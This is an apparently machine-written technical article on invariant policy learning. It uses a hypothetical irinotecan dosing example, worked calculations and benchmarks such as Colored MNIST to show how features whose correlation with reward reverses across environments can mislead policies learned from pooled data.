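# Features whose correlation with reward changes sign across environments, and how invariance tests exclude them from policies

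## Environments, hidden causes and policies learned from logged data

A policy is a rule that chooses an action, such as a dose for a patient or an advertisement for a website visitor, based on what the decision maker can observe about the case. People learn many policies from records of past decisions, then apply them in places that contributed no records. A policy that did well on the records can do badly in a new place even when the action has the same effect there. This happens when the policy relies on a measurement that predicts the outcome only because both depend on something nobody recorded, and that dependence differs from place to place.

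Irinotecan, a chemotherapy drug for colorectal and other cancers, shows how such a situation can arise. The body turns part of the drug into SN-38, a far more toxic substance that attacks the tumour, and the enzyme UGT1A1 then inactivates it. The same enzyme clears bilirubin, a pigment that ordinary blood tests measure. *Clinical Implications of UGT1A1 Polymorphisms in Anticancer Therapy* (Vitale, Drago and colleagues, 2026) reviews the inherited variants that slow both processes. Carriers can have raised bilirubin, and they have a higher risk of severe diarrhoea and of neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells. The UK guideline *UGT1A1 genotype testing for irinotecan* (Chauhan, Dello Russo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a 30% cut in the first dose for patients with two such variants. But testing is far from routine, so a hospital's records may well include a patient's bilirubin level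 but not their UGT1A1 genotype.

Suppose a computer learns a rule for the first dose from the records of several such hospitals. High bilirubin is associated with the weak enzyme there, so the rule reduces the dose when bilirubin is high. A new hospital then adopts the rule. Many of its patients take another medicine that raises bilirubin without affecting SN-38, but its doctors avoid prescribing that medicine to anyone with a family history of jaundice, because such patients are more likely to be carriers. Most patients with high bilirubin at this hospital therefore have a normal enzyme, and the rule underdoses them while giving carriers the full dose.

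The new hospital is hypothetical, and the example depends on its unusual medicine. Drugs that block UGT1A1 would not work because, as Vitale and colleagues note, they mimic the variant. The common cause, the UGT1A1 variant, is real. Marcuello, Altés and colleagues (2004), in *UGT1A1 gene variations and irinotecan treatment in patients with metastatic colorectal cancer*, followed 95 patients and found severe diarrhoea in 7 of the 10 who had two copies of the most common variant, 15 of the 45 with one copy and 7 of the 40 with none. Bilirubin also differed by genotype, but its level before treatment was nearly the same in patients who went on to have severe diarrhoea (9.6 micromoles per litre) and those who did not (9.1). In this sample, bilirubin was a poor substitute for the gene even without a second hospital where the correlation reverses.

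Each hospital is called an environment, written e, which means a setting with its own distribution of data. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021), the source of most of the definitions below, uses rough proxies for continents as environments in a study of the blood thinner warfarin. A feature is an observed variable that a policy may use. Bilirubin is one feature, X1, and the patient's general fitness can serve as another, X2. The action A is the first dose, full or reduced. The reward R is a numerical score of the outcome, where higher is better. The genetic variant is a hidden cause, U. A policy π gives the probability π(a | x) of taking action a when the features have value x.

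The environment labels matter as much as the measurements. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. Their example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the background is an unreliable guide. Shuffling the two sets of photographs together before training, as is common practice, discards this evidence.

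### Learning from logged decisions

The standard model for one-off decisions of this kind is the contextual bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, whose player learns an arm's payout only by pulling it. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes a round in which the decision maker sees the features of a case, picks an action, and observes the reward for that action only. For example, a doctor who reduces a patient's dose never sees how the same patient would have done on the full dose.

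The action in each round does not affect the features of later cases. The first dose of irinotecan fits this description reasonably well. Later doses do not, because doctors adjust them to the patient's blood counts and tolerance of earlier cycles. A model of the whole course of treatment would have to track the patient's state from one cycle to the next.

In the offline version of the problem the learner cannot experiment. It receives a fixed log of features, actions and rewards, which some earlier decision maker produced by following an initial policy, π⁰. The task is to find a policy with a high value, where the value of π is the expected reward when π chooses the actions:

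V(π) = E[R], with A drawn from π(· | X).

The log does not show this number directly, because π and π⁰ choose differently. One remedy is to weight each recorded reward in proportion to π(a | x) / π⁰(a | x), the ratio of the new policy's probability of the recorded action to the initial policy's. If the initial policy gave the reduced dose to a quarter of the patients with high bilirubin, and the new policy gives it to all of them, then each such patient who received the reduced dose counts four times and each who received the full dose counts zero times. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that evaluating new policies in this way requires logging probabilities that are available and above zero for every action, since reweighting cannot supply rewards for a dose that no patient received.

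Reweighting becomes erratic when the two policies differ greatly, because a few records then carry most of the weight. The alternative is to estimate the value from a fitted model of the reward, which is steadier but wrong wherever the model is wrong. Dudík and colleagues combine the two methods, so that the estimate is accurate if either the reward model or the model of the old policy is good. All three methods estimate the value of π for patients like those in the log, so none of them helps with a change of hospital.

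### Structural causal models and their graphs

Reasoning about what changes between hospitals and what stays the same requires a description of how the data arise. A structural causal model describes this with one equation for each variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. With the dose held fixed, we consider three variables. U measures how weak the enzyme is, X1 is the bilirubin reading relative to the average, and R is the outcome.

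U := ε_U

X1 := U + ε_1

R := −U + ε_R

The noise terms ε are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance one. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left. The graph of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here X1 ← U → R. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) explains that no route along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. U is a hidden confounder of X1 and R, an unobserved variable that affects both.

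When a patient's reading is X1 = 2, on average half of that excess comes from the enzyme and half from noise, so the expected value of U is 1 and the expected reward, E[R | X1 = 2], is −1. An intervention that sets the reading to 2, whatever the patient's enzyme is like, replaces the equation for X1 with X1 := 2 and so deletes the arrow from U to X1. The expected value of U then stays at 0, and so does the expected reward, written E[R | do(X1 = 2)]. Similarly, a pill that only lowered bilirubin would improve the blood test but not change the side effects.

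Saengkyongam and colleagues use such models to represent only two kinds of change. A new policy replaces the equation for A, and a new environment replaces equations for the features X or the hidden causes U. The equation for the reward, R := f(X, U, A, ε_R), keeps the same f everywhere. This strong assumption is what lets evidence from one hospital apply to another. Even with the same f, a learner who cannot observe U may find that the relation between R and the observed variables differs between hospitals.

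This happens because bilirubin is a collider, a variable with two causes, and so has arrows pointing into it from both the enzyme variant and the other medicine. Suppose that one patient in five at a hospital carries the variant, half the patients take the medicine, and the two facts are independent. Suppose also that bilirubin is high whenever at least one of them holds. Out of 100 patients, 60 then have high bilirubin. Among these 60, all 10 who do not take the medicine carry the variant, compared with 10 of the 50 who take it. The two facts are independent across the whole hospital but strongly dependent among patients with high bilirubin, because if one cause of a high reading is absent, the other must be present.

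Conditioning on a variable means fixing its value in this way, or looking only at cases that share a value. Choosing whom to study is also conditioning. Marcuello and colleagues excluded patients with apparent jaundice, which has both genetic and other causes, so those causes may be statistically dependent in their sample but not in the wider population.

The rule for reading independence off a graph has the name d-separation. It concerns paths, meaning any sequence of connected arrows regardless of direction, and a set S of variables on which one conditions. S blocks a path in either of two circumstances:

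- The path runs through a member of S at which no two arrowheads meet, as in → M → or ← M →.
- The path runs through a collider, → M ←, and S contains neither M nor any variable that M affects, directly or through others.

If S blocks every path between two variables, S d-separates them, and they are independent given S. According to *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026), which follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this holds for every probability distribution compatible with the graph. The converse requires a further assumption called faithfulness, which is that variables connected by an open path given S are dependent given S. Faithfulness can fail if the effects along two open paths cancel exactly.

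In the dosing problem, the rule applies to a graph that includes the environment e, here the hospital, as a node. The hospital influences both features (e → X1 and e → X2), the enzyme influences bilirubin and the outcome (U → X1 and U → R), and fitness influences the outcome (X2 → R). A policy that uses fitness alone adds the path X2 → A → R. Conditioning on fitness blocks every path that leaves e through X2, because X2 is in S and is not a collider on those paths. The remaining path, e → X1 ← U → R, is blocked by the collider X1 unless X1 is also in S. The distribution of reward given fitness is therefore the same in every hospital, which makes fitness an invariant set. Adding bilirubin to S opens the remaining path, because among patients with the same bilirubin reading, the hospital gives information about the enzyme and, through it, about the reward.

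### Worst-case value

A policy has a separate value in each environment, and choosing between policies requires some way to combine these values. An average needs weights, and nobody can supply a weight for a hospital that has not yet appeared. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore judge a policy by the environment in which it does worst:

V^ℰ(π) = inf over e in ℰ of E^{π,e}[R].

Here ℰ is the set of all environments under consideration, including those without data, and E^{π,e}[R] is the expected reward of π in environment e. The infimum is the greatest number that none of the values falls below, which for a finite list is the minimum. A policy worth 0.9 in two hospitals and −0.5 in a third has a worst-case value of −0.5, so it ranks below a policy worth 0.3 in all three, even though its average is higher (about 0.43). That ranking is easy to defend for a drug with dangerous side effects,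 but less so for advertisements.

Whether the criterion is sensible depends on the choice of ℰ. Arjovsky and colleagues apply the same idea to prediction, using the largest error in place of the smallest reward. The hypothetical environments they allow include one in which somebody switches off the Sun. A policy chosen for a very wide ℰ has to be extremely cautious, but if ℰ is no wider than the training hospitals, the criterion gives no protection in a new one. Data exist for only some members of ℰ, so no method can find the best worst-case policy without an assumption that connects the hospitals in the log to the rest.

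Someone who knows where the policy will be deployed, and has some data from or about that environment, can instead optimize the policy's value there. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) assemble the reward relation for a specified target environment from several sources, each of which shares a different part of the target's mechanism.

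The obvious alternative to a special method is to pool the records, training on all of them together and ignoring which hospital each came from. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, with enough data, pooling solves the worst-case problem whenever the observed features account for all the influence of the environment on the reward. The best action for a given x is then the same in every hospital, so a single policy is best in all of them, and therefore in the worst case. The best action is hard to estimate for patients of a type that was rare in the log, and a new hospital may have many of them, but more data of the same kind would solve this problem. The argument fails when one of the features has a hidden cause, because the best action for a given x may then depend on the hospital.

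### Confounding of features and confounding of actions

Much of the literature on learning from logged decisions deals with a different hidden confounder, one that affects both the action and the reward. Suppose the doctors who produced the log could see that some patients were frail, did not record it, and gave those patients the reduced dose and everyone else the full dose. Suppose also that frail patients have a reward of 0.4 on either dose and the others 0.8. The average reward in the log is then 0.8 for the full dose and 0.4 for the reduced one, even though the dose made no difference. The mistake is to treat E[R | X = x, A = a], the average over patients with features x who happened to receive dose a, as E[R | X = x, do(A = a)], the average if every patient with features x received it. Liao and colleagues correct for this with auxiliary variables, such as an instrument, which shifts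 the action and affects the reward only through it.

The confounder in the irinotecan example affects a feature and the reward. The initial policy used only recorded features, so among patients with the same features, the choice of dose carries no information about the enzyme, and the logged comparison between doses is valid within any one hospital. However, because U influences a feature, its distribution given x may change between environments. If U also directly influenced the action, its distribution given x and a would differ from its distribution given x alone. Both problems can occur in the same log, but Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that U does not directly influence the action so that they can study the changes between environments.

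Assigning doses at random would remove the frailty problem, because doctors' private judgement could no longer affect the choice, but it would not fix the bilirubin problem. A policy learned from a perfectly randomised trial in the original hospitals would still reduce the dose at high bilirubin readings, because the reduced dose is the right one there, and it would still give the full dose to the carriers in the new hospital.

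## How a hidden cause makes a feature's correlation with reward change sign

The hospital whose carriers tend to have low bilirubin required an unusual medicine and cautious prescribing. Saengkyongam and colleagues reduce this kind of situation to two features, two actions and one hidden cause, and a single coefficient sets the direction of the unreliable correlation:

U := ε_U

X1 := γ_e U + ε_1

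X2 := α_e + ε_2

R := β1 X2 + U + ε_R, if A = 0

R := β2 X2 − U + ε_R, if A = 1

The policy chooses A based on X1 and X2. The noise terms are independent with mean zero. In the paper's simulations and the calculations below, they are also normal with variance one.

In the dosing example, A = 0 is the reduced dose and A = 1 the full dose. U is again the weakness of the enzyme, relative to the average. On the reduced dose, the reward rises with U because only patients with a weak enzyme keep enough of the toxic substance to fight the tumour. On the full dose, the reward falls with U because of the side effects. The coefficients β1 and β2 measure how much fitness, X2, helps on each dose. They have no subscript e because they are the same in every hospital, as is the effect of U. Hospitals differ only in the average fitness of their patients, α_e, and in γ_e, which links the enzyme to bilirubin.

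The coefficient γ_e can be negative even if the enzyme's biological effect is unchanged, because it adds up all the routes from the enzyme to the reading, including those through doctors' decisions. Suppose a weak enzyme raises bilirubin by one unit per unit of U everywhere, but in the new hospital the other medicine adds an amount M. Doctors there avoid giving it to likely carriers, so M = −2U plus noise. Bilirubin is then U + M plus noise, which equals −U plus noise.

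### From the coefficient to the expected reward

Conditioning on bilirubin opens the path e → X1 ← U → R, so the expected value of U at a given reading depends on the hospital. For two normal variables with mean zero that are related in this linear way, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line through zero. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the variable we condition on. Here the covariance of U and X1 is γ_e, and the variance of X1 is γ_e² from the enzyme plus 1 from the noise. Therefore

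E[U | X1 = x] = γ_e x / (γ_e² + 1).

The slope is +1/2 when γ_e = 1 and −1/2 when γ_e = −1. In the first hospital, for a patient with a reading of 2, U contributes an expected +1 to the reward on the reduced dose and −1 on the full dose. In the second hospital, the signs are reversed.

This can happen even though the equation for R never changes. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, write the general relation for prediction problems in which some causes of the outcome are unobserved. In the dosing model it becomes

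P_e(R | X1, X2, A) = ∫ P(R | U, X2, A) P_e(U | X1) dU.

The first factor under the integral is the fixed mechanism that produces the reward. The second is the distribution of the hidden cause among patients with a given reading, which varies by hospital.

The reversal also appears in the ordinary correlation coefficient. Let β1 = 1 and α_e = 0, and let every patient receive the reduced dose, so that R = X2 + U + ε_R. The variance of R is 3, the variance of X1 is 2 at either value of γ_e, and their covariance is γ_e. The correlation is γ_e / √6, which is about +0.41 in the first hospital and −0.41 in the second. Bilirubin accounts for a sixth of the variance in reward in both hospitals, so it looks equally useful when each hospital is examined alone.

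### Reading the correlation one action at a time

These figures hold for patients on one dose. If the first hospital instead chooses each patient's dose by coin toss, bilirubin has a covariance with the reward of +1 among patients on the reduced dose and −1 among those on the full dose, so the covariance over all patients is zero. Bilirubin is still very useful for choosing the dose. If β1 = β2, the expected reward for a patient with reading x is x higher on the reduced dose than on the full one. An analyst who screened features by their overall correlation with reward would discard bilirubin as uninformative, and would also miss the reversal, because the overall correlation is zero in the second hospital too.

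Unequal assignment can produce the opposite mistake, an apparent sign change when γ_e is the same everywhere. If a hospital gives the reduced dose to a randomly chosen fraction p of its patients, the overall covariance between bilirubin and reward is (2p − 1)γ_e. Suppose two hospitals both have γ_e = 1, but one gives the reduced dose to 75% of patients and the other to 25%. Their overall covariances are +0.5 and −0.5. The signs differ only because the hospitals give the reduced dose at different rates, and the same policy is best in both.

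The quantity to compare between environments is therefore the expected reward for given features and a given action. One reason Saengkyongam and colleagues give for testing each action separately is that differences between environments can cancel across actions. The correlation coefficient is less reliable for comparing environments, because an initial policy that chose doses by bilirubin narrows the range of bilirubin readings within each dose group, which changes the coefficient.

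The choice of action depends only on the difference between the actions' expected rewards. If U raised the reward equally for both doses, a reversal in U's correlation with bilirubin would not affect the choice. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) opens with a model of this kind.

### Weaker, shifted or reversed

Most differences between environments are less drastic than a reversal. The table gives the model's results for five values of γ_e, with β1 = β2 = 1.

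| γ_e | Expected U at a reading of 2 | Correlation of X1 with R on the reduced dose | Better dose at a reading of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.52 | reduced |
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.41 | reduced |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.26 | reduced |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no difference |
| −1 | −1.0 | −0.41 | full |

As long as γ_e is positive, the rule "reduce the dose when bilirubin is above average" gives the better dose on average, although the advantage varies. When β1 and β2 differ, a change in the size of γ_e can change the decision for borderline patients, even if its sign stays the same. For example, if β1 − β2 = 1 and a patient has X1 = 1 and X2 = −0.9, the reduced dose is better by 0.1 at γ_e = 1 and worse by 0.1 at γ_e = 0.5. These errors are small because they affect only patients for whom the two doses are nearly equal. By contrast, a change of sign is worst for patients with the most extreme readings, for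 whom the choice of dose matters most.

The hospitals in the rows for 2 and 0.5 have equal slopes, and the expected reward is the same function of the features in both. But the distribution of reward differs, because among patients with the same reading, the variance of U is 0.2 in one hospital and 0.8 in the other. The two features together are therefore not an invariant set, which requires the whole distribution of reward to be the same, even though a single policy is best in both hospitals.

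Measurement error can weaken this kind of correlation but cannot reverse it. In a simulation, Zuo and Wang add noise with a standard deviation of up to 4 to the feature that stands in for the hidden cause. With their settings for the other variables, the correct weight on that feature falls from 1/2 to 1/18, and it would stay positive however much noise they added. The correlation reverses only if something else affects the feature in the opposite direction, as the selective prescribing does, and strongly enough to outweigh the original link.

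A shift in the mean of X2 is harmless by comparison. If one hospital's patients are one unit fitter, the average reward on the reduced dose rises by β1, but the expected reward for a given fitness and dose and the correlation between fitness and reward on that dose do not change.

Human genetics gives a rough idea of how often proxies weaken and how often they reverse. Association studies look for DNA markers that are more common in people with a disease or trait. A marker often has no effect of its own, but people tend to inherit it together with a nearby variant that does. The functional variant is the hidden cause and the marker is the feature, although they are linked by shared inheritance, not causation. Carlson, Matise and colleagues (2013), in *Generalization and Dilution of Association Results from European GWAS*, compared the effects of 68 markers for body mass index, type 2 diabetes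 and blood lipids in European Americans and five other American populations. For 17 markers, the effect differed significantly in at least one of the other populations. Of the 15 whose strength could be reliably compared, 14 were weaker outside the European American group. No marker had significant effects in opposite directions. Most of the weakening occurred in African Americans, where looser links between markers and functional variants could account for it, though the data did not rule out every other explanation.

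Reversals can still occur at proxy markers. Clarke and Cardon (2010), in *Aspects of observing and claiming allele flips in association studies*, conclude that a genuine reversal requires the marker's correlation with the causal variant to have opposite signs in the two populations, as γ_e does in the dosing model. This becomes more likely as populations diverge. The genetic evidence suggests that a sign change should not be the default expectation for every unstable feature, and that a few similar training environments may well contain no sign changes.

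### What pooling does to the slope

Pooling combines the hospitals' covariances and variances before dividing covariance by variance to get the slope. If equal numbers of patients come from hospitals with γ_e = +1 and γ_e = −1, and all receive the reduced dose, the average covariance between bilirubin and reward is zero, so the pooled slope is also zero. A learner that fits a line to these records gives bilirubin no weight, in effect excluding it without running any test.

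That protection depends on the share of patients from each hospital. If 90% come from the first hospital, the pooled slope is 0.4, which is also the slope in a single hospital with γ_e = 0.5. We therefore can't tell from the pooled slope alone whether a feature is weak everywhere or strong in most places and reversed in a few.

Pooling also gives no protection when the training hospitals agree on the sign. With equal numbers of patients from hospitals with γ_e = +1 and γ_e = +0.5, the average covariance is 0.75, the average variance of bilirubin is 1.625, and the pooled slope is about 0.46. This is slightly above 0.45, the midpoint of the two separate slopes, because bilirubin varies more in the first hospital, which gives that hospital more influence on the line. The correct slope in a new hospital with γ_e = −1 is −0.5. More patients from the original two hospitals would make the estimate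 of 0.46 more precise but would not bring it closer to −0.5.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this last point for prediction. In its simulation, a hidden cause enters one feature with a coefficient of +1 in training and −1 in testing. A predictor that uses this feature has a mean squared error about 18 times as high in testing as in training, and larger samples do not reduce the ratio. The ratio is this high because the simulation has little noise. If every noise term had variance one, as in the dosing model, the same equations would give a ratio of about 1.6.

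Pooling populations may have hidden a reversal in research on dyslexia. *Opposite Associations between Individual KIAA0319 Polymorphisms and Developmental Dyslexia Risk across Populations* combined seven case-control studies, with 2,711 cases and 2,991 controls, and five family studies. Across all the samples, none of six markers in or near the gene KIAA0319 was associated with dyslexia. In separate analyses by population, one marker had opposite associations with dyslexia in the European and Asian groups. Earlier studies had also found opposite trends in samples from Cardiff and Toronto. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and it is not yet known whether a hidden functional variant is responsible for the reversal.

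### The difference from Simpson's paradox

A hidden cause can also produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. For example, two hospitals of equal size could each have a bilirubin variance of 2 and an expected reward that rises by 1/2 for each unit of bilirubin. In the first, average bilirubin and average reward are both 0. In the second, average bilirubin is 4 and average reward is −4, because the patients there are sicker for some unrecorded reason. The line fitted to the pooled records then has a slope of −1/2.

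That is the same slope as in the single hospital with γ_e = −1, but the two situations call for different responses. In Simpson's paradox, every hospital has the same slope, and pooling their data gives a misleading one. Fitting a separate baseline for each hospital recovers the common slope, which is a sensible guide to a third hospital of the same kind. Separate baselines do not help with a sign-changing feature, because its slope differs between hospitals.

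Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give an example of the first kind. The outcome depends on an observed feature and a hidden confounder whose mean differs greatly between environments. The outcome rises with the feature in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. When they add summary statistics of the feature in each environment, such as its mean, standard deviation and quantiles, the regression recovers the upward slope. These statistics help because the confounder shifts the feature's distribution, so they contain information about the confounder.

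In the dosing model, by contrast, bilirubin is normal with mean zero and variance 2 whether γ_e is +1 or −1, and it is independent of fitness in both cases. Two hospitals with opposite signs of γ_e but the same α_e therefore have identical distributions of features. Even with a million blood tests from a new hospital, nobody could determine the sign of γ_e there without rewards or enzyme measurements.

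### Features that are effects of the outcome

A feature's correlation with reward can also change sign without a hidden common cause, if the outcome influences the feature. Suppose a computer predicts how well patients did on chemotherapy from the number of follow-up visits in their records. One hospital calls patients back when they do badly, so many visits indicate a poor outcome. Another hospital transfers such patients to a specialist clinic, so many visits in its own records indicate a good outcome. The graph is e → X ← R, where e is the hospital, X is the number of visits and R is the outcome. Conditioning on X makes the outcome depend on the hospital.

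In the introductory example of Arjovsky and colleagues, one feature causes the outcome, and the outcome plus noise gives a second feature. The environments differ in a noise variance σ² that affects the first feature and the outcome. A regression on both features gives the second a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is about 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. The weight varies with σ² but can never become negative, because the second feature increases with the outcome in every environment.

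Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, let that equation vary. In one of their examples, the outcome is a label, 0 or 1. For labels 0 and 1 respectively, the spurious feature is −1 and +1 in the first training environment, −0.5 and +0.5 in the second, and +1 and −1 in the test environment. A classifier that uses only the sign of this feature makes no errors in training and gets every test case wrong. The training environments differ only in the strength of the feature, so nothing in them indicates that its sign could reverse. The coloured digits on which Arjovsky and colleagues test their method follow the same pattern.

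If hospitals recorded the UGT1A1 genotype and it captured U completely, bilirubin would add no further information, and a policy could use the genotype instead. But a feature that is an effect of the outcome stays informative even when every cause of the outcome is recorded, because it also carries information about the outcome's own noise. Recording every cause therefore does not make it safe to pool the data and use every feature.

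The simplest version of this structure cannot occur for a policy, because the reward of an action comes after the features used to choose it. For example, a doctor choosing the first dose does not yet know the number of follow-up visits. The structure still occurs when the reward depends on a state that already exists but that nobody has observed. A doctor who must decide whether a patient has an infection sees symptoms that the infection caused, and the reward depends on whether the decision is correct. The infection is then a hidden cause of both the feature and the reward. If its link to a symptom reverses between hospitals, the result is the same as when γ_e reverses.

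## What a policy loses when the correlation changes sign

If a hospital with γ_e = −1 adopts a policy learned where γ_e = 1, some of its patients get the wrong dose. The harm depends on how many patients' doses depend on their bilirubin, and on how much the dose affects them. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that such a policy does harm but give no values for their two-feature example, so the figures below are calculated from its equations.

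### One policy in two hospitals

Let β1 = 1, β2 = −1 and α_e = 0, and let every noise term have variance one. These coefficients keep the arithmetic simple but do not describe real patients, since β2 = −1 means fitness lowers the reward on the full dose. If β1 and β2 were equal, fitness would not affect the choice of dose, and a policy without bilirubin would have no information for choosing one.

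Let W = X2 + U. The reward is W plus noise on the reduced dose and −W plus noise on the full dose, so the reduced dose is better whenever W is positive. A policy cannot use W directly, because W includes the hidden cause U. The best substitute is the expected value of W given the features, which in the training hospital is the score T = X2 + X1/2. With enough records, the learned policy gives the reduced dose when T is positive and the full dose when T is negative.

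To find the value of this policy, note that W and T are both normal with mean zero. The expected value of W at a given score is therefore T × Cov(W, T) / Var(T). The policy earns this amount when T is positive and minus this amount when T is negative, so its average reward depends on the average size of T regardless of sign. For a normal variable with mean zero, that average is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times the standard deviation. Hence

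V = 0.798 × Cov(W, T) / √Var(T).

In the training hospital the covariance and the variance are both 1.5, and the policy earns 0.98. In the new hospital the variance is still 1.5, because the features have the same distribution there. The covariance drops to 0.5 because a high U now lowers the score while raising W, so the policy earns 0.33. A policy that uses fitness alone has T = X2, with a covariance and variance of 1 in both hospitals, so it earns 0.80 in both, compared with 0 for choosing doses by coin toss.

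The two policies give the same dose to about four in five patients, so the whole difference between them comes from the remaining fifth. Using bilirubin gains these patients an average of 0.9 each in the training hospital but loses them 2.4 each in the new one. The loss is larger because the policies disagree only when bilirubin favors a different dose than fitness does and outweighs it. In the training hospital, fitness is still evidence against the chosen dose, which limits the gain. In the new hospital, bilirubin and fitness are both evidence against that dose.

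### The value at other strengths of the correlation

For a hospital with any coefficient γ, the covariance is 1 + γ/2 and the variance is 1 + (γ² + 1)/4. The policy trained at γ = 1 therefore earns

V(γ) = 0.798 × (1 + γ/2) / √(1 + (γ² + 1)/4).

The table compares it with the fitness-only policy and with the best policy for someone who knows the hospital's γ.

| γ | Both features, trained at γ = 1 | Fitness only | Best policy for that hospital |
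|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| −4 | −0.35 | 0.80 | 1.11 |

The first two policies have the same value when 1 + γ/2 equals the square root in the formula. Squaring both sides gives 1 + γ + γ²/4 = 5/4 + γ²/4, so γ = 0.25. Using bilirubin therefore lowers reward even in some hospitals where its correlation keeps the original sign. The policy gives bilirubin a weight of 1/2 everywhere, while the correct weight at γ = 0.1 is about 0.1. At γ = 0, bilirubin is pure noise, and using it lowers the value from 0.80 to 0.71.

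That loss is small compared with the loss from a reversal. At γ = −2 the two-feature policy does no better than a coin toss, and as γ becomes more negative its value approaches −0.80. If γ can take any value across the possible hospitals, the worst-case value is −0.80 with bilirubin and 0.80 without it.

### More records from the same hospitals

With more records from the training hospital, the estimated weight on bilirubin converges to 1/2, and the policy's value in the hospital with γ = −1 converges to 0.33.

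Records from different hospitals can help, though often not by much. Pooling hospitals with γ = 1 and γ = 0.5 gives the slope of 0.46 calculated earlier, which raises the value at γ = −1 only to 0.36. When a tenth of the patients in the log come from a hospital with γ = −1, the slope is 0.4 and the value rises to 0.42.

### Regret in simulated environments

Saengkyongam and colleagues compare the same two kinds of policy in a simulation with three actions. They draw the effects of X2 and U on each action's reward at random, and draw γ_e and α_e from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. Each policy learns from 10,000 logged observations, from two training environments in one version and six in the other. One policy uses both features, and the other uses only X2, which the researchers know in advance to be the invariant set.

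They then apply both policies to new environments and calculate the regret, which is how far a policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's in that environment. They plot the regret against how far the new environment's γ_e and α_e are from their training averages. In both versions, the regret of the X2 policy stays below a fixed bound however far the new environment is from training, while the regret of the two-feature policy is unbounded.

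Because γ_e is equally likely to be positive or negative, two random environments share a sign half the time, but six all share a sign with probability 1/32. The six training environments therefore very probably included both signs, and pooling them still did not protect the two-feature policy.

Testing a finite number of environments cannot prove that a policy's regret is bounded, but the dosing example shows why the fitness-only policy's regret is. That policy lacks only the information bilirubin could have given about U, and its regret never exceeds 0.33, whatever the values of γ_e and α_e. The two-feature policy's regret is also bounded when α_e = 0, at about 1.9, but it grows without limit when average fitness changes too. At α_e = 10 and γ_e = −20, nearly every patient should get the reduced dose, and the fitness-only policy gets a reward of 10.0. The two-feature policy gets only 6.4,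 because extreme bilirubin readings override fitness in patients for whom the dose now matters a lot. Doubling both coefficients widens the gap from 3.6 to 6.8, because a larger shift in average fitness increases the reward lost to the two-feature policy's errors.

### Colored MNIST

The standard demonstration of a reversal in prediction is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers label each image by its digit, then flip the label at random in 25% of cases. They then assign one colour, red or green, to each of the two labels, and give an image the colour of its final label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

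The label noise is essential to the design. Reading every digit correctly gives the right label for only 75% of the images, while colour alone gives it for 85% of the training images. When the two disagree in training, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule for the pooled training data ignores the digit completely. That rule gets 10% of the labels right in the test environment.

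Arjovsky and colleagues trained a neural network on the pooled data and averaged the results of ten runs. It reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, where guessing would give 50%. The best possible rule would average 85% on new images from the training environments, so the network must have memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy was above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it also made a little use of the digits. A network trained on the same images without colour scored 73.0% in the test, and the researchers' method, invariant risk minimisation, scored 66.9%.

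As in the dosing example, the unstable feature gives a small gain in training and a much larger loss after the reversal. Relying on colour instead of the digit adds 10 percentage points in the training environments and subtracts 65 in the test.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, held out each of the three environments in turn for testing. Pooled training scored 10.0% on the reversed environment, but 71.8% and 72.8% on the other two. In those two cases the training data included the reversed environment, so colour agreed with the label in only about half of the pooled images, and the network relied on the digit, which predicted the label better. The opposite signs nearly cancelled, as they do in a log with equal numbers of patients from hospitals with γ_e = +1 and −1.

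*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a more realistic test than coloured digits. It uses computer-generated photographs of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the hardest version, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches or in snow, and labradors and corgis only in deserts or on mountains. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds. A network trained on the pooled images scored 47% on this version and between 51% and 73% on five others, where guessing would give 25%. These losses are serious but smaller than in Colored MNIST. One likely reason is that the labels have no added noise, so the background never predicts the label better than the dog does.

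### Why ordinary validation favours the harmful feature

Analysts usually choose between candidate models by setting aside part of their data and picking the model that does best on it. This procedure, called validation, protects against patterns that appear in the training sample by chance. But the correlation between bilirubin and reward also holds among new patients at the training hospital, so it appears in that hospital's held-out records too, and validation on those records doesn't protect against it.

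In the dosing example, the two-feature policy is better in the training hospital, by 0.98 to 0.80. If the hospital assigned doses by coin toss and an analyst compared the two policies by reweighting the rewards of held-out patients, the two-feature policy would score higher about 86% of the time with 50 patients, about 98% of the time with 200, and almost always with 1,000. More validation data from this hospital therefore makes the analyst more likely to choose the harmful policy.

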